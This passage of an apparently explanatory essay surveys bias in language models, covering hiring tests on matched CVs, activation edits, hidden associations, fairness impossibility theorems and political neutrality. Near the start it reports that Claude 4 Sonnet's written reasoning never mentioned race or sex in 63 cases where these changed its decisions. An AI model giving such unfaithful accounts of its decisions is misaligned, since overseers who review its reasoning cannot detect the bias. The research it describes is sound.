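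Telling the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but adding an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. Testing either change alone would have led to the wrong conclusion about their combined effect.

Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that phrases about diversity on Meta's careers page were responsible, but similar gaps remained after they deleted those phrases. Their experiments do not identify the cause, which may be post-training that overcorrects for stereotypes.

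The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet invited Black and female applicants 10 to 11 percentage points more often, and for 63 CVs its decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or sex. Its written reasoning mentioned neither in those 63 cases. Reading a model's reasoning may become even less useful as a check if models need to write out less of it. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. For a company that screens applicants, comparing decisions on matched CVs is a much safer check than reading the reasons a model gives.

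### Editing internal representations

A model turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which it passes from layer to layer. Some concepts correspond roughly to a direction in the space of these numbers, so researchers can edit out such a concept without retraining the model.

In 2016, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues tried to reduce gender bias in word embeddings, an earlier technique that represents each word as a fixed list of numbers. They found a direction that separated words like "he" from words like "she" and removed it from other words. Three years later, Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg showed in *Lipstick on a Pig* that this kind of fix could be superficial. According to Chand and colleagues, the bias disappeared along the chosen direction, but the biased words still clustered together.

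Karvonen and Marks used a gentler edit on four open models. They averaged the activations for descriptions of people from each of two groups, for instance White and Black people. The difference between the averages, after some rescaling, gave a direction u of length one, and the point halfway between the two groups along that direction gave a number b. While the model was reading an application, they replaced each activation v with

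v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

The quantity v·u measures how far the activation lies along the direction. After the edit, v′·u equals b for every applicant, regardless of race. If one group averaged 4 on this scale and the other 2, every applicant would move to 3. The edit leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. The researchers made the same correction for sex, in every layer.

The remaining gaps were below 2.5 percentage points in every setting and usually below 1. The directions came from short artificial scenarios but also worked on real CVs, even when the only clue to race was membership of an alumni group at a historically Black college such as Howard or Morehouse. Removing names from a CV would not hide that clue. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, two of the models lost less than half a percentage point, while Gemma-3 27B lost 1.1 points and Gemma-3 12B lost 3.7.

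This is stronger evidence than a better score on a list of stereotypes, because the researchers measured decisions in settings unlike the one where they had found the directions. They did not test whether race could still be recovered from the rest of the activations, so Gonen and Goldberg's objection may still apply. But any remaining information about race matters less if it no longer changes who gets an interview. Making the edit requires access to a model's internals, which a business that only rents the model from its developer does not have.

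Other researchers try to find the individual components behind a stereotype. *BiasGym* (Islam, Borenstein et al., 2025) trains a model to associate an invented country with a trait such as always being late. It then finds the attention heads (components that pass information between words) that contribute most to the stereotyped answers, and switches them off. The paper reports that this also weakened stereotypes about real countries, including ones that were not used to find the heads. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (Lin, Li et al., 2026) holds the values of selected neurons constant just before the model's output, and reports less bias in three models with little loss of performance.

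### Biases that direct questions miss

Many methods reduce the biases that a model states openly. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) showed that these methods can leave less visible ones. Earlier research had concentrated on what models say about African Americans, while this study found racial prejudice in decisions based on a person's dialect.

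Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, found a similar discrepancy across many more stereotypes. GPT-4 did very well on standard tests of bias. When a question gave too little information to choose between two people, it correctly declined to choose 98% of the time. The researchers then used an indirect test modelled on the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to measure automatic associations in people. The model receives a list of words and must write one of two names or groups after each. For the stereotype about gender and science,

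score = (share of the girls' words from the humanities) + (share of the boys' words from the sciences) − 1.

In one answer, GPT-4 assigned seven subjects to "girl", five of them humanities, and seven to "boy", five of them sciences. The score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43, where 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect match with the stereotype. In another answer, GPT-4 assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant words to "black". Across eight models, Bai and colleagues found biased associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes.

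A model forced to pair words with groups might be completing a familiar pattern, which would show that it knows the stereotype but not that it relies on it. The researchers therefore also had GPT-4 make decisions. It wrote profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then chose which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. It tended to give Ben the management workshop. When the association score was one point higher, the odds of a discriminatory decision were 2.7 times as high. This link is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers deliberately matched the decisions to the word lists and had GPT-4 complete both tasks in a single prompt.

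The form of the question also mattered. GPT-4 made fewer biased decisions when it judged one person at a time and answered yes or no. When it had to allocate two jobs, it tended to recommend the White candidate for the executive post and the Black candidate for the secretarial one. The models that Karvonen and Marks tested favoured Black applicants for interviews. These results don't contradict each other, because the models and tasks differ, but they make it risky to describe a model as generally biased for or against a group. Training that pushed every decision further in favour of Black candidates could reduce the bias in allocating jobs and worsen the bias in choosing whom to interview.

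Newer models still show hidden associations, though not uniformly. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) reports that seven models showed no bias when asked directly, but in an indirect test, most results linked negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender".

Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, gave the test of Bai and colleagues to models with and without written reasoning before the answer. Across 15 stereotypes, Claude Opus 4.1's average score fell from 0.59 to 0.18 with reasoning. For OpenAI, the average was 0.41 for GPT-4.1 without reasoning and 0.13 for o3 with it, but the two models may differ in other ways. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average fell only from 0.52 to 0.49, and Llama 3.3's stayed at 0.46.

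Apsel and Jones also tested words such as "cause", which is neutral in itself but often appears near words like "damage". Reasoning did not weaken these associations, so it doesn't seem to suppress learned associations in general, but it may help some models recognise a stereotype and apply norms from their post-training. If so, it would help with tasks where the stereotype is easy to recognise, such as a list of careers next to the names Ben and Julia. It seems less likely to help in hiring, where Karvonen and Marks found that the benefit of reasoning disappeared once the employer became more selective.

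A model could also acquire new biases after its developer has tested it. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* that models developed new social biases when they learned by trying out options. Correcting the training text cannot remove biases that come from another source.

### Does bias shrink or only move?

These experiments are compatible with two accounts of what happens when developers reduce bias. On one, the bias only moves to other groups or less visible forms. On the other, the total falls, although some bias remains. To compare the accounts, one has to say what the total is. A simple version is

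T = w₁|b₁| + w₂|b₂| + … + wₙ|bₙ|,

where each b is a measured bias, such as a stereotype score's distance from 50, and each w reflects how much that bias matters. If bias only moves, T stays about the same after a correction.

The results for Llama 3 8B are a counterexample to the strict version of that claim. With equal weights, its four distances from 50 add up to 73.6 before correction and 7.2 after BiasUnlearn. The mathematics of training does not require T to stay constant, and Chand and colleagues found some helpful side effects as well as harmful ones. Correcting one bias can also reduce another when the two share a source. Liu and colleagues point out that race and religion overlap in society, and that training against one bias may adjust the features behind both.

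But BiasUnlearn targeted all four of the biases in that total, so the result does not rule out that bias shifted to age, disability or dialect. The interview gaps that Karvonen and Marks reduced concerned only race and sex, with two groups for each. A model could also get a stereotype score of 50 by favouring the stereotype in every item about one nationality and its opposite in every item about another, even though it would be treating both groups according to a fixed idea of them.

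The second account is more plausible on current evidence for biases that developers have identified and measured. Several methods substantially reduced known biases, and the best did so without much damage to the model. Displacement seems to be a common side effect of crude corrections, but not an inevitable result of correction. There is too little evidence to tell whether biases nobody has measured have increased or decreased overall.

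A better experiment would use a large current model and a correction method that has been shown to work. Before applying the method, the researchers would choose untargeted biases, some close to the targeted bias and some distant from it, and measure them through the model's decisions as well as its word associations. They would report bias and coherence separately. They would also make random edits of the same size to copies of the model. If untargeted biases grew as much after the random edits as after the correction, the cause would be the disturbance from editing the model. If they grew only after the correction, by about as much as the targeted bias shrank, that would be strong evidence of displacement.

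The test sets would have to be large enough to detect such changes. Chand and colleagues had 78 items about religion and 827 about profession. If the true score is 50, the standard error of the measured score is √(0.25/78), or about 5.7 percentage points, for religion and 1.7 for profession. Religion showed both the largest improvements and the largest deteriorations among the untargeted biases. Chand and colleagues suggest that models represent religion in close connection with other traits, but they acknowledge that the small number of items may have exaggerated the changes.

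## Why definitions of fairness between groups conflict

When a model predicts facts about people, it can be mathematically impossible to bring every measured bias to zero, because several common measures of group disparity conflict with each other. Adding up measured biases, as the total T does, can therefore misleadingly suggest that a good enough method would eliminate them all.

Researchers proved that definitions of fairness conflict after a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that scores American criminal defendants for their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, which made the tool, replied that the label was equally reliable for both groups, because about the same share of Black and white defendants labelled high-risk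 did reoffend. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both findings were correct and that equal reliability made unequal errors unavoidable.

### How different base rates force a gap

Suppose a public health insurer uses a language model to read applications and flag those that seem ineligible. Four quantities matter for each group of applicants:

- The *base rate*, p, is the share of applicants who really are ineligible.
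- The *false positive rate*, FPR, is the share of eligible applicants whom the model flags by mistake.
- The *false negative rate*, FNR, is the share of ineligible applicants whom the model misses.
- The *precision*, also called positive predictive value or PPV, is the share of flagged applicants who really are ineligible.

Out of N applicants, pN are ineligible, and the model correctly flags (1 − FNR)pN of them. By the definition of precision, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV mistaken flags for every correct one. Dividing the number of mistaken flags by the number of eligible applicants, (1 − p)N, gives Chouldechova's identity:

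FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Here are invented figures for two groups of 1,000 applicants, with a precision of 0.8 and a false negative rate of 0.2 in both:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 20% |
| Ineligible applicants | 500 | 200 |
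| Correct flags | 400 | 160 |
| Mistaken flags | 100 | 40 |
| Eligible applicants | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

An eligible person in Group A is four times as likely as one in Group B to be flagged by mistake. With a model of this quality, the insurer can equalize the false positive rates only by creating another disparity between the groups. It could flag another 120 eligible people in Group B at random, which would raise the false positive rate there to 20%. But precision in Group B would fall to 50%, and nobody in Group A would be better off. Or it could ignore a random three quarters of the flags in Group A. The false positive rate there would fall to 5% and precision would stay at 80%, but the insurer would miss 80% of the ineligible applicants in Group A and only 20% of those in Group B.

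In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. The ratio of reoffenders to non-reoffenders, p/(1 − p), was therefore 1.04 for Black defendants and 0.64 for white defendants. If precision and false negative rates were equal across the two groups, the false positive rate would have to be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The actual gap was larger because COMPAS also had a lower false negative rate for Black defendants.

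There are two exceptions. If the base rates are equal, the identity allows all the other rates to be equal too. If the model predicts perfectly, precision is 1 and the false positive rate is zero in every group.

### The same conflict in probability scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for models that give probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. They considered three conditions. *Calibration within groups* requires, for example, that 70% of the people in each group with a score of 70% have the predicted property. The two balance conditions require that people who have the property get the same average score in both groups, and that people who don't have it also get the same average score in both groups.

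The proof needs only averages. If the scores in a group are calibrated, the average score equals the base rate p. Let y be the average score of people with the property and x the average score of people without it. Then

(1 − p)x + py = p.

The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. With base rates of 50% and 20%, the equation becomes x + y = 1 for one group and 4x + y = 1 for the other. The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. With equal base rates, the two equations are identical, so other solutions exist. For example, giving everyone the base rate as their score satisfies all three fairness conditions but is useless.

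The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies equally to a panel of human judges. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a test for carriers of a disease that is more common in women than in men. An imperfect test must either misstate the risk for at least one sex or give one sex higher average scores among carriers or among healthy people.

A third common demand is that a model select the same share of each group. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that when base rates differ, a useful but imperfect score can satisfy at most one of equal selection rates, equal error rates and equal meaning for each group.

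They also prove that a model that passes any finite list of criteria can still fail another. For example, two groups could have the same average score while one group's scores cluster in the middle and the other's lie at the extremes. Any difference between the groups' data violates some possible criterion, but nobody may have a reason to care about that criterion.

### Which criteria does fairness require?

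The conflict between precision and error rates arises only when there is a fact to predict and the groups have different base rates. It can affect a language model that screens applications or detects hate speech. It does not affect a model that chooses a pronoun for a fictional nurse, because there is no correct choice. It also does not affect hiring experiments with matched CVs, because the applicants differ only in apparent race or sex and so have equal base rates.

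Even where the criteria conflict, fairness may not require all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes several positions. Brian Hedden argues that calibration within groups is the only one of these statistical measures that fairness requires, because without it the same score would be different evidence about different people. Babic and Johnson King treat a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as a warning sign that a decision-maker doesn't care equally about each group. The insurer's model would pass their test because it makes 100 of each kind of error in Group A and 40 of each in Group B. An eligible applicant in Group A could still reasonably object to facing four times the risk of error that an eligible applicant in Group B faces.

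Green and Hu make the more basic objection that calling a conflict between statistics an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory". This seems right as a reading of the theorems, which show that some statistical guarantees are incompatible but not which of them a fair institution ought to make. The choice depends partly on what happens to the people a model selects. An insurer that rejects everyone the model flags should worry much more about mistaken flags than one that only asks them for another document.

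### Can a general-purpose model be fair?

In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) make the broader claim that a general-purpose language model cannot be fair in the rigorous sense developed for narrower systems, even on a single serious measure.

An old remedy for bias is to hide sensitive information. A lender can delete the gender column from its records, but a collection of text has no such column. In one example, a sentence says that Alice had an easy time on a trip to South America because she grew up in Portugal. Deleting "Portugal" breaks the sentence, and replacing it with "a country" removes the hint that she visited Brazil, where people speak Portuguese. Models can also guess an author's age, location and gender from Reddit posts that never state them.

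This is a convincing argument against cleaning the training text, but hiding an attribute was never a reliable way to achieve fairness. COMPAS did not use race, and its error rates still differed by race. A model may also need the attribute to answer accurately. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, point out that compulsory military service in the United States applies to men but not to women. They tested ten models on 16,000 questions about when groups should be treated differently, and found that existing methods of reducing bias could backfire.

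The next argument is that a general-purpose model serves too many populations and has too many uses to be fair in all of them. Anthis and colleagues cite a theorem from *Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021), which implies that no fixed rule can guarantee equal selection rates in every possible population unless it accepts everyone or rejects everyone. Any other rule would have selection rates of 100% and 0% in a population where one group contains only people it accepts and the other only people it rejects.

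Real populations are less extreme, but they still vary. Lechner and colleagues describe a designer whose data contain 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from another, and a local bank branch with 80 applicants from the first group and 37 from the second. A correction that works for the full data may fail at the branch.

The theorem is narrower than the conclusion Anthis and colleagues draw from it, that no useful model can perform fairly across all populations. A perfectly accurate model would have equal error rates in every population, so it would be fair by that standard. Lechner and colleagues do prove a theorem about error rates, but it applies to ways of encoding data for later use. Apart from trivial cases, no encoding can both allow accurate predictions on two different tasks and guarantee that every rule built on it will have equal error rates across groups on both tasks. That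 matters to a regulator who wants to release data that nobody can misuse, but a hospital only needs the rule it uses to be fair to its own patients.

Anthis and colleagues have a stronger argument about the amount of work involved. Ten attributes with two values each produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, so even a test with 10,000 people would average fewer than ten per combination. Different uses also require different treatment of the same attribute. Gender should not affect a loan decision, but it may be essential to a medical decision or an email about a conflict at work. A developer would have to change how a model uses gender in one task without changing it in the others, which Anthis and colleagues call infeasible with current methods. The edit to a model's activations that Karvonen and Marks tested partly addresses this, because a company could apply it when the model reads job applications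 and leave it off for medical questions. But someone would still have to decide whether to apply it for each use and test the result.

A model's bias in one use also doesn't reliably predict its bias in another. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) compared seven models on three abstract tests of gender stereotypes and three realistic writing tasks: bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary software users and exercises for people learning English. The model that looked least biased on the abstract tests was no more likely than a randomly chosen model to be the least biased on the realistic tasks. Results on the realistic tasks were largely uncorrelated with each other. The study covered only seven models, all now old, but it gives good reason not to infer general fairness from fairness in one task.

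### Why fair parts can make an unfair whole

Many products combine a language model with other systems, such as an image generator. Anthis and colleagues argue that this makes fairness harder to guarantee, because the whole product can be unfair even when each part is fair on its own. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) proves that this can happen, using the example of two advertisers competing for one space on a web page.

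Suppose a woman and a man are equally qualified for a job, and the employer bids to show each of them its advertisement half the time. A seller of household goods bids for the woman 80% of the time and for the man 20% of the time, because she is more interested in buying such goods. Each advertiser treats people who are alike for its own purposes alike. But if the seller always outbids the employer, the chance of seeing the job advertisement is

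(1 − 0.8) × 0.5 = 10% for the woman and

(1 − 0.2) × 0.5 = 40% for the man.

Dwork and Ilvento prove that problems of this kind can arise for any two tasks that distinguish between people at all, however ties are settled. They also give a remedy, in which the website first picks one of the two advertisers at random, with equal chances, and only then checks whether that advertiser wants to bid. Each person then sees the job advertisement 25% of the time. Fair components can therefore make a fair system, but someone has to design the combination to be fair and test the complete system.

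Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not develop their own claims mathematically. The theorems they rely on rule out certain guarantees, such as equal selection rates in every possible population. The broader claim, that no one can make a general-purpose model fair across its many uses, is a judgment about how much work this would take and what current methods can do. It may well be right today, but unlike Chouldechova's identity, which is a mathematical result, it could change with better methods or easier testing.

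### What changes when small differences are acceptable

All the conflicts between measures described so far concern exact equality, which few institutions need. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) let precision and both error rates differ between groups within a margin of 5 percentage points. They found many workable combinations of these rates when base rates differed by up to 10 points, and sometimes by up to 20.

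Suppose Group B's base rate in the insurer's figures were 40% instead of 20%. The model could then correctly flag 320 of its 400 ineligible applicants and mistakenly flag 90 of its 600 eligible ones.

| | Group A | Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 40% | 10 points |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% | 0 points |
| False positive rate | 20% | 15% | 5 points |
| Precision | 80% | 78% | 2 points |

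All three measures are within the margin. With the original base rate of 20%, they could not all be within it unless Group A's rates also changed. Even if both of Group B's error rates were 15%, the lowest the margin allows, its precision would be only 59%.

Bell and colleagues also examined five real datasets, covering exams, loans, diabetes, employment and other outcomes. For 29 of the 32 combinations of an outcome and an attribute such as sex or race, it was possible to select a group of people that met all three conditions. One of the three failures involved a German-language exam in Ukraine, where the base rates were 27% for rural students and 9% for urban ones. The gap between racial groups in data on New York travel times was slightly larger but caused no failure, probably because those base rates were closer to 50%.

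These results are limited because the researchers searched for suitable selections using the real outcomes, which a model would not know in advance. They proved that fair selections exist, but they say finding a model that makes them is an open problem. Comparing combinations of attributes, such as race and sex together, also tends to widen the gaps in base rates and leave fewer options.

A margin in percentage points can also allow a large relative difference between groups. Suppose a more accurate model had false positive rates of 6% in Group A and 1% in Group B, and missed 20% of ineligible applicants in both. With the original base rates, its precision would be 93% and 95%, so it would pass all three tests, but eligible people in Group A would be six times as likely as those in Group B to be flagged by mistake.

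Anthis and colleagues state that these measures of fairness cannot hold together in real-world environments, "even to an approximation". This is too strong. One of the papers they cite, by Kleinberg and colleagues, does contain a theorem about approximate fairness. If scores meet the three conditions with a relative error of at most ε, then either the base rates differ by no more than f(ε) or prediction is within f(ε) of perfect, where

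f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4).

For an error of 5%, f(ε) is about 0.32, so the theorem allows base rates to differ by as much as 32 percentage points. Most of the differences that Bell and colleagues studied were much smaller. With an error of 1%, the limit is about 10 points. The conflict is severe when base rates are far apart and the margin is narrow, but otherwise it may have little practical importance.

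Matsui Smola and Smola show how the cost grows with the difference in base rates. For a yes-or-no decision,

(gap in selection rates) + (larger gap in error rates) ≥ (gap in base rates) × |1 − FNR − FPR|.

The last factor measures how well the model separates the two kinds of applicant within a group. If both error rates are 20% in both groups, the right-hand side is 0.3 × 0.6, or 18 percentage points, which matches the difference between the 50% of Group A and the 32% of Group B that the model flags. If the base rates differed by only 5 points, the gap in flag rates would be 3 points.

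Another approach is to apply different criteria to different stages of a decision. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes work by Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar showing that a model's scores can sometimes be calibrated while the decisions based on them have equal error rates. By Chouldechova's identity, the precision of those decisions will still differ, but users can trust the scores equally for both groups.

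### Naming the measure and the setting

A promise that a model "treats all groups fairly" is too vague to check, because a model can pass one reasonable measure and fail another. A usable standard has to specify the measure. For the insurer, this might be the share of eligible applicants whom the model flags by mistake, since they could lose health care they are entitled to. A school that uses a model to offer extra tutoring might care more about the false negative rate, because the worst error is overlooking a student who needs help.

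The standard must also specify how to calculate the gap. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which, for most of the models, one measure of disparity was close to zero and another was infinite, even though both were calculated from the same answers. The models rarely gave any group a favourable answer, and some measures give very different results when outcomes are rare. For example, if one group gets a favourable answer once in 1,000 times and another never does, the difference is only 0.1 percentage points, but the ratio is infinite. The paper notes that no threshold for calling a model unfair is generally accepted, so the standard must set its own margin.

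Naming the setting means stating the task, the population and the groups to compare, and testing the whole system that people will use. A result for applications in one region may not hold in another region, where the base rates may differ, or for the same model on a different task. The developer or the institution using the model would need to repeat the test for each important use.

All these choices should come before the test. Otherwise, the insurer could advertise that its flags are equally reliable for both groups while a critic reported that eligible people in Group A were four times as likely to be flagged by mistake, and both claims would be true.

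## Whether a contested political question has a neutral answer

Nobody can look up the correct answer to whether abortion should be legal, so it is unclear what an answer free of political slant would be. Insurance eligibility is different, because an insurer can eventually find out whether an applicant was eligible, and a tester can then count a model's mistakes. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that no answer to a contested political question is free of slant. They define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and conclude that developers can only approximate it.

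Part of their case is about biased training text and biased raters and adds little to Resnik's argument. The rest is about neutrality itself and would apply even to a model that had learned nothing objectionable from its data.

### Whether every answer takes a side

According to Fisher and colleagues, every response to a political question takes some position, because even a neutral response affirms values such as tolerance and civility. Iwasa (2010), whom they cite, argues in *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* that the reasons for being neutral cannot be neutral either. For example, a chatbot that sets out both sides of the abortion debate implies that both deserve a hearing, which may offend someone who regards abortion as murder.

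But deciding whether to be neutral on abortion is different from taking a position on abortion. In *Liberal Neutrality*, the political philosopher Alan Patten calls neutrality a "downstream" value, which people can adopt for reasons that are not neutral. In one of his examples, the United States stays out of a dispute between Denmark and Norway to preserve its friendship with Sweden, which is also staying out. The motive is partial to Sweden, but the policy favours neither Denmark nor Norway. Similarly, a company might want an even-handed chatbot only because it hopes to sell to both parties' supporters, and that motive does not slant the chatbot's answers.

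A moderate view is also a political view, so a developer who looks for neutrality in the political centre is still taking a political position. Iwasa supports this point with an example in which two people want a state to supply some good in the amounts −4 and 6. The state can be neutral by supplying 1, which is five units from each. If a third person wants 1, that amount now favours the newcomer, and no other number is equally far from all three. Iwasa adds that the state could approach neutrality by supplying an absurd amount that nobody wants, such as 1,000, but this is true only of ratios. The three distances would be 1,004, 994 and 999, which differ by about 1%, but the gap between the largest and the smallest would be 10 units, compared with 5 if the state supplied 1.

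A government has to choose one amount, but a chatbot can report what all three people want, and why, without recommending any amount. The objection therefore works against a chatbot that recommends a twelve-week limit on abortion as the sensible compromise. It is much weaker against one that describes the main positions, although someone must still decide which positions to include and how much space to give each.

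### Silence and the choice of a baseline

Fisher and colleagues also argue that a model cannot become neutral by staying silent, because inaction favours the stronger side. In a well-known example from the philosopher Alan Montefiore, two children quarrel and each asks their father for support. If he stays out of it, the older and stronger child will win.

Joseph Raz discussed the example in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) and drew a different lesson from it. He defined neutrality as helping or hindering the parties equally, and doing so because the effect is equal. The father can be neutral by this definition, but he is then unfair to the weaker child. The example therefore shows that neutrality is sometimes wrong, but not that it is impossible.

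Raz had another argument that does threaten the possibility of neutrality. Uruguay had no relations with either side in a war between Somalia and Ethiopia. Suppose it could have exported something that both countries needed but only one was short of. If withholding help counts as hindering, Uruguay would have had to supply the country with the shortage to be neutral. On the ordinary understanding, however, starting such shipments in the middle of a war would have broken its neutrality. Whether Uruguay was neutral depends on the baseline used to measure help and hindrance, and Raz held that there are always several baselines and no rational grounds for preferring one.

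Wojciech Sadurski, a critic of Raz, proposed judging neutrality by what the warring parties could rationally expect from outsiders. Iwasa objects that rational expectations vary with people's assumptions. The objection is fair for a war, but a company can largely settle what people should expect from a chatbot by announcing a rule and keeping to it. If the chatbot writes campaign speeches for everyone else who asks, it hinders a candidate by refusing. If it refuses to write any campaign speeches, a candidate who can afford speechwriters will benefit, but the chatbot has applied the same rule to everyone.

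### What a tester can observe

Fisher and colleagues also argue that nobody can tell whether an attempt at neutrality has succeeded, because the effects of an action are uncertain and the intentions behind it are hidden. This is a problem of evidence, and an attempt could still succeed without anyone being able to confirm it, just as a coin can be fair even if nobody has tossed it often enough to be sure.

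Many defenders of political neutrality do not ask for equal effects. Freeman (2020), in *Democracy, Religion & Public Reason*, accepts that no government can feasibly make its laws neutral in their effects on religions and ways of life, but thinks that laws can be neutral in their aim. Neutrality of aim means that the state does nothing intended to favour one comprehensive doctrine, or general view of how to live, over another. John Rawls, the most influential of these defenders, took a similar view in *Political Liberalism* (1993), claiming neutrality of aim for his own theory of justice but not neutrality of effect.

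The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* explains that, because aims are difficult to check, some philosophers apply the neutrality requirement to the reasons officials give in public. But a policy can have a neutral public reason and still favour one side, as when a government promotes one religion for the sake of civil peace. A company could tell its chatbot to avoid the subject of immigration so as not to upset anyone. That reason favours no party, but the rule may help a party that wants immigration discussed less.

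Patten suggests looking at what each side receives, which he calls *neutrality of treatment*. Suppose a town opens a field to any group that wants to play a team sport. Many residents play softball, but too few play cricket to make up a game. The rule helps softball players far more, yet it gives both groups the same right to use the field. Testers can check a chatbot's treatment of two sides with paired requests like Anthropic's, without having to know anyone's intentions or predict the outcome of an election.

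Fisher and colleagues also point out that a model's answers are partly random, so a model that is neutral on average can still be slanted in a particular case. Let s be the slant of one answer, from −1 for the far left to 1 for the far right. Opposite slants can cancel out in an average, as they can in a political compass score, but a standard can also limit how often single answers go wrong:

P(|s| > ε) ≤ δ,

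where ε is the largest acceptable slant and δ is the largest acceptable share of answers that exceed it. If δ is 0.1% and mistakes are independent, someone who asks 20 political questions has at most a 2% chance of getting even one answer outside the margin. No developer can promise that such an answer will never occur, but a low rate is an achievable aim.

### Neutrality between named parties

These arguments rule out neutrality towards every possible viewpoint, including the view that neutrality is wrong, but few people need a chatbot to be neutral in that sense. Fisher and colleagues allow that a narrower kind, *neutrality of justification*, may be possible for those who accept values such as tolerance. It requires only that political principles not rest on the claim that one conception of the good life is superior.

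An even narrower goal is neutrality between two named parties on a named question. In a referendum on abortion, for example, a chatbot helping both campaigns write leaflets could give each side equally thorough drafts, check both sides' facts by the same standard and refuse the same kinds of request. The case for impossibility does not rule this out. Even Iwasa's calculation has a neutral solution when there are only two people.

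A third group, or someone who thinks abortion should never be put to a vote, might still complain that the chatbot had left them out. Patten accepts such limits, since on his account a state has no reason to be neutral towards views that deny other people a fair chance to live by their own values. Deciding who counts as a party is therefore a political choice, and a developer has to defend it on grounds other than neutrality.

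Fisher and colleagues take the idea of approximating neutrality from Raz, who wrote that it "can be a matter of degree". But Iwasa reads Raz as denying that anyone can even approximate neutrality between conceptions of the good. The two claims are compatible if degrees of neutrality only make sense relative to a baseline. Comparing two chatbots to see which is closer to neutral is clearly meaningful only once people have agreed on the parties, the question and what counts as equal help.

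### Six approximations and their costs

Fisher and colleagues propose eight ways to approximate neutrality. Two of them consist of telling users about a bias that remains. The other six change which answers people get:

| Technique | Formal definition | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | M(x) = ∅ | Withholds useful information and frustrates users |
| Avoidance | dist(M(x), y*) > k | Can confuse users or hint at an opinion |
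| Reasonable pluralism | M(x) = {y₁, …, yₘ} | Makes answers long; someone must decide what is reasonable |
| Uniform neutrality | M(x given K) ≈ M(x given L) | Rules out personal advice |
| Reflective neutrality | A user with leaning j gets model Mⱼ | Can reinforce what users already believe |
| Neutrality through diversity | Var(M₁(x), …, Mₙ(x)) > k | Gives users contradictory answers; some systems may spread misinformation |

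M(x) is model M's answer to request x, and ∅ is an empty answer. For avoidance, y* is a direct answer, dist measures the difference in meaning, and k is a threshold that somebody has to choose. The answers y₁ to yₘ are all the reasonable viewpoints. K and L are different sets of background information, such as the states where two users live.

Refusal is easy to understand and treats everyone alike, provided the model refuses both sides equally often. It can also do harm, for example by keeping members of a minority from learning their rights. An avoidant model gives related information instead of refusing. If a user asks what share of a budget should go to schools, it might reply that schools serve children aged 5 to 18. Replying that schools now get 30% would be more informative, but could sound like an endorsement of that figure.

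The term "reasonable pluralism" comes from Rawls, who thought that reasonable people in a free society will always hold conflicting views. He left "reasonable" vague, so a developer must decide which views qualify. Reflective neutrality avoids that decision by matching each user's own opinions. Fisher and colleagues compare this to a therapist who repeats a patient's thought without judging it, but a chatbot that agrees with everyone may do more than repeat their thoughts.

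The formal definitions are much looser than the ideas behind them. A soup recipe given in reply to a question about school budgets would count as successful avoidance, because it is very far in meaning from a direct answer. A model that told every user to vote for the same party would satisfy uniform neutrality. The definition of diversity can rate a lopsided market as more diverse than a balanced one. Nine chatbots with a slant of −1 and one with a slant of 1 have a variance of 0.36, while five chatbots spread evenly from −0.5 to 0.5 have a variance of 0.125.

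Uniform treatment is also hard to achieve across languages. *Clash of Languages* (2026) tested 11 models in 16 languages on 14 social and political topics, asking for the case in favour, the case against and a neutral account. A model's neutral point shifted with the language of the request. On the regulation of AI, it varied about three times as much between languages as between models. The pattern also changed from topic to topic, so a developer could not remove the variation with a single correction for each language.

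### What some earlier models did

Fisher and colleagues ran a small experiment to see which of these techniques ten models used. All ten models have since been superseded. The questions included 44 about voting from official American websites, 48 based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and a set on 150 disputed political topics. The researchers decided which kind of answer would be best for each group of questions, and GPT-4o labelled the answers, including its own.

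| Type of answer | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek R1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
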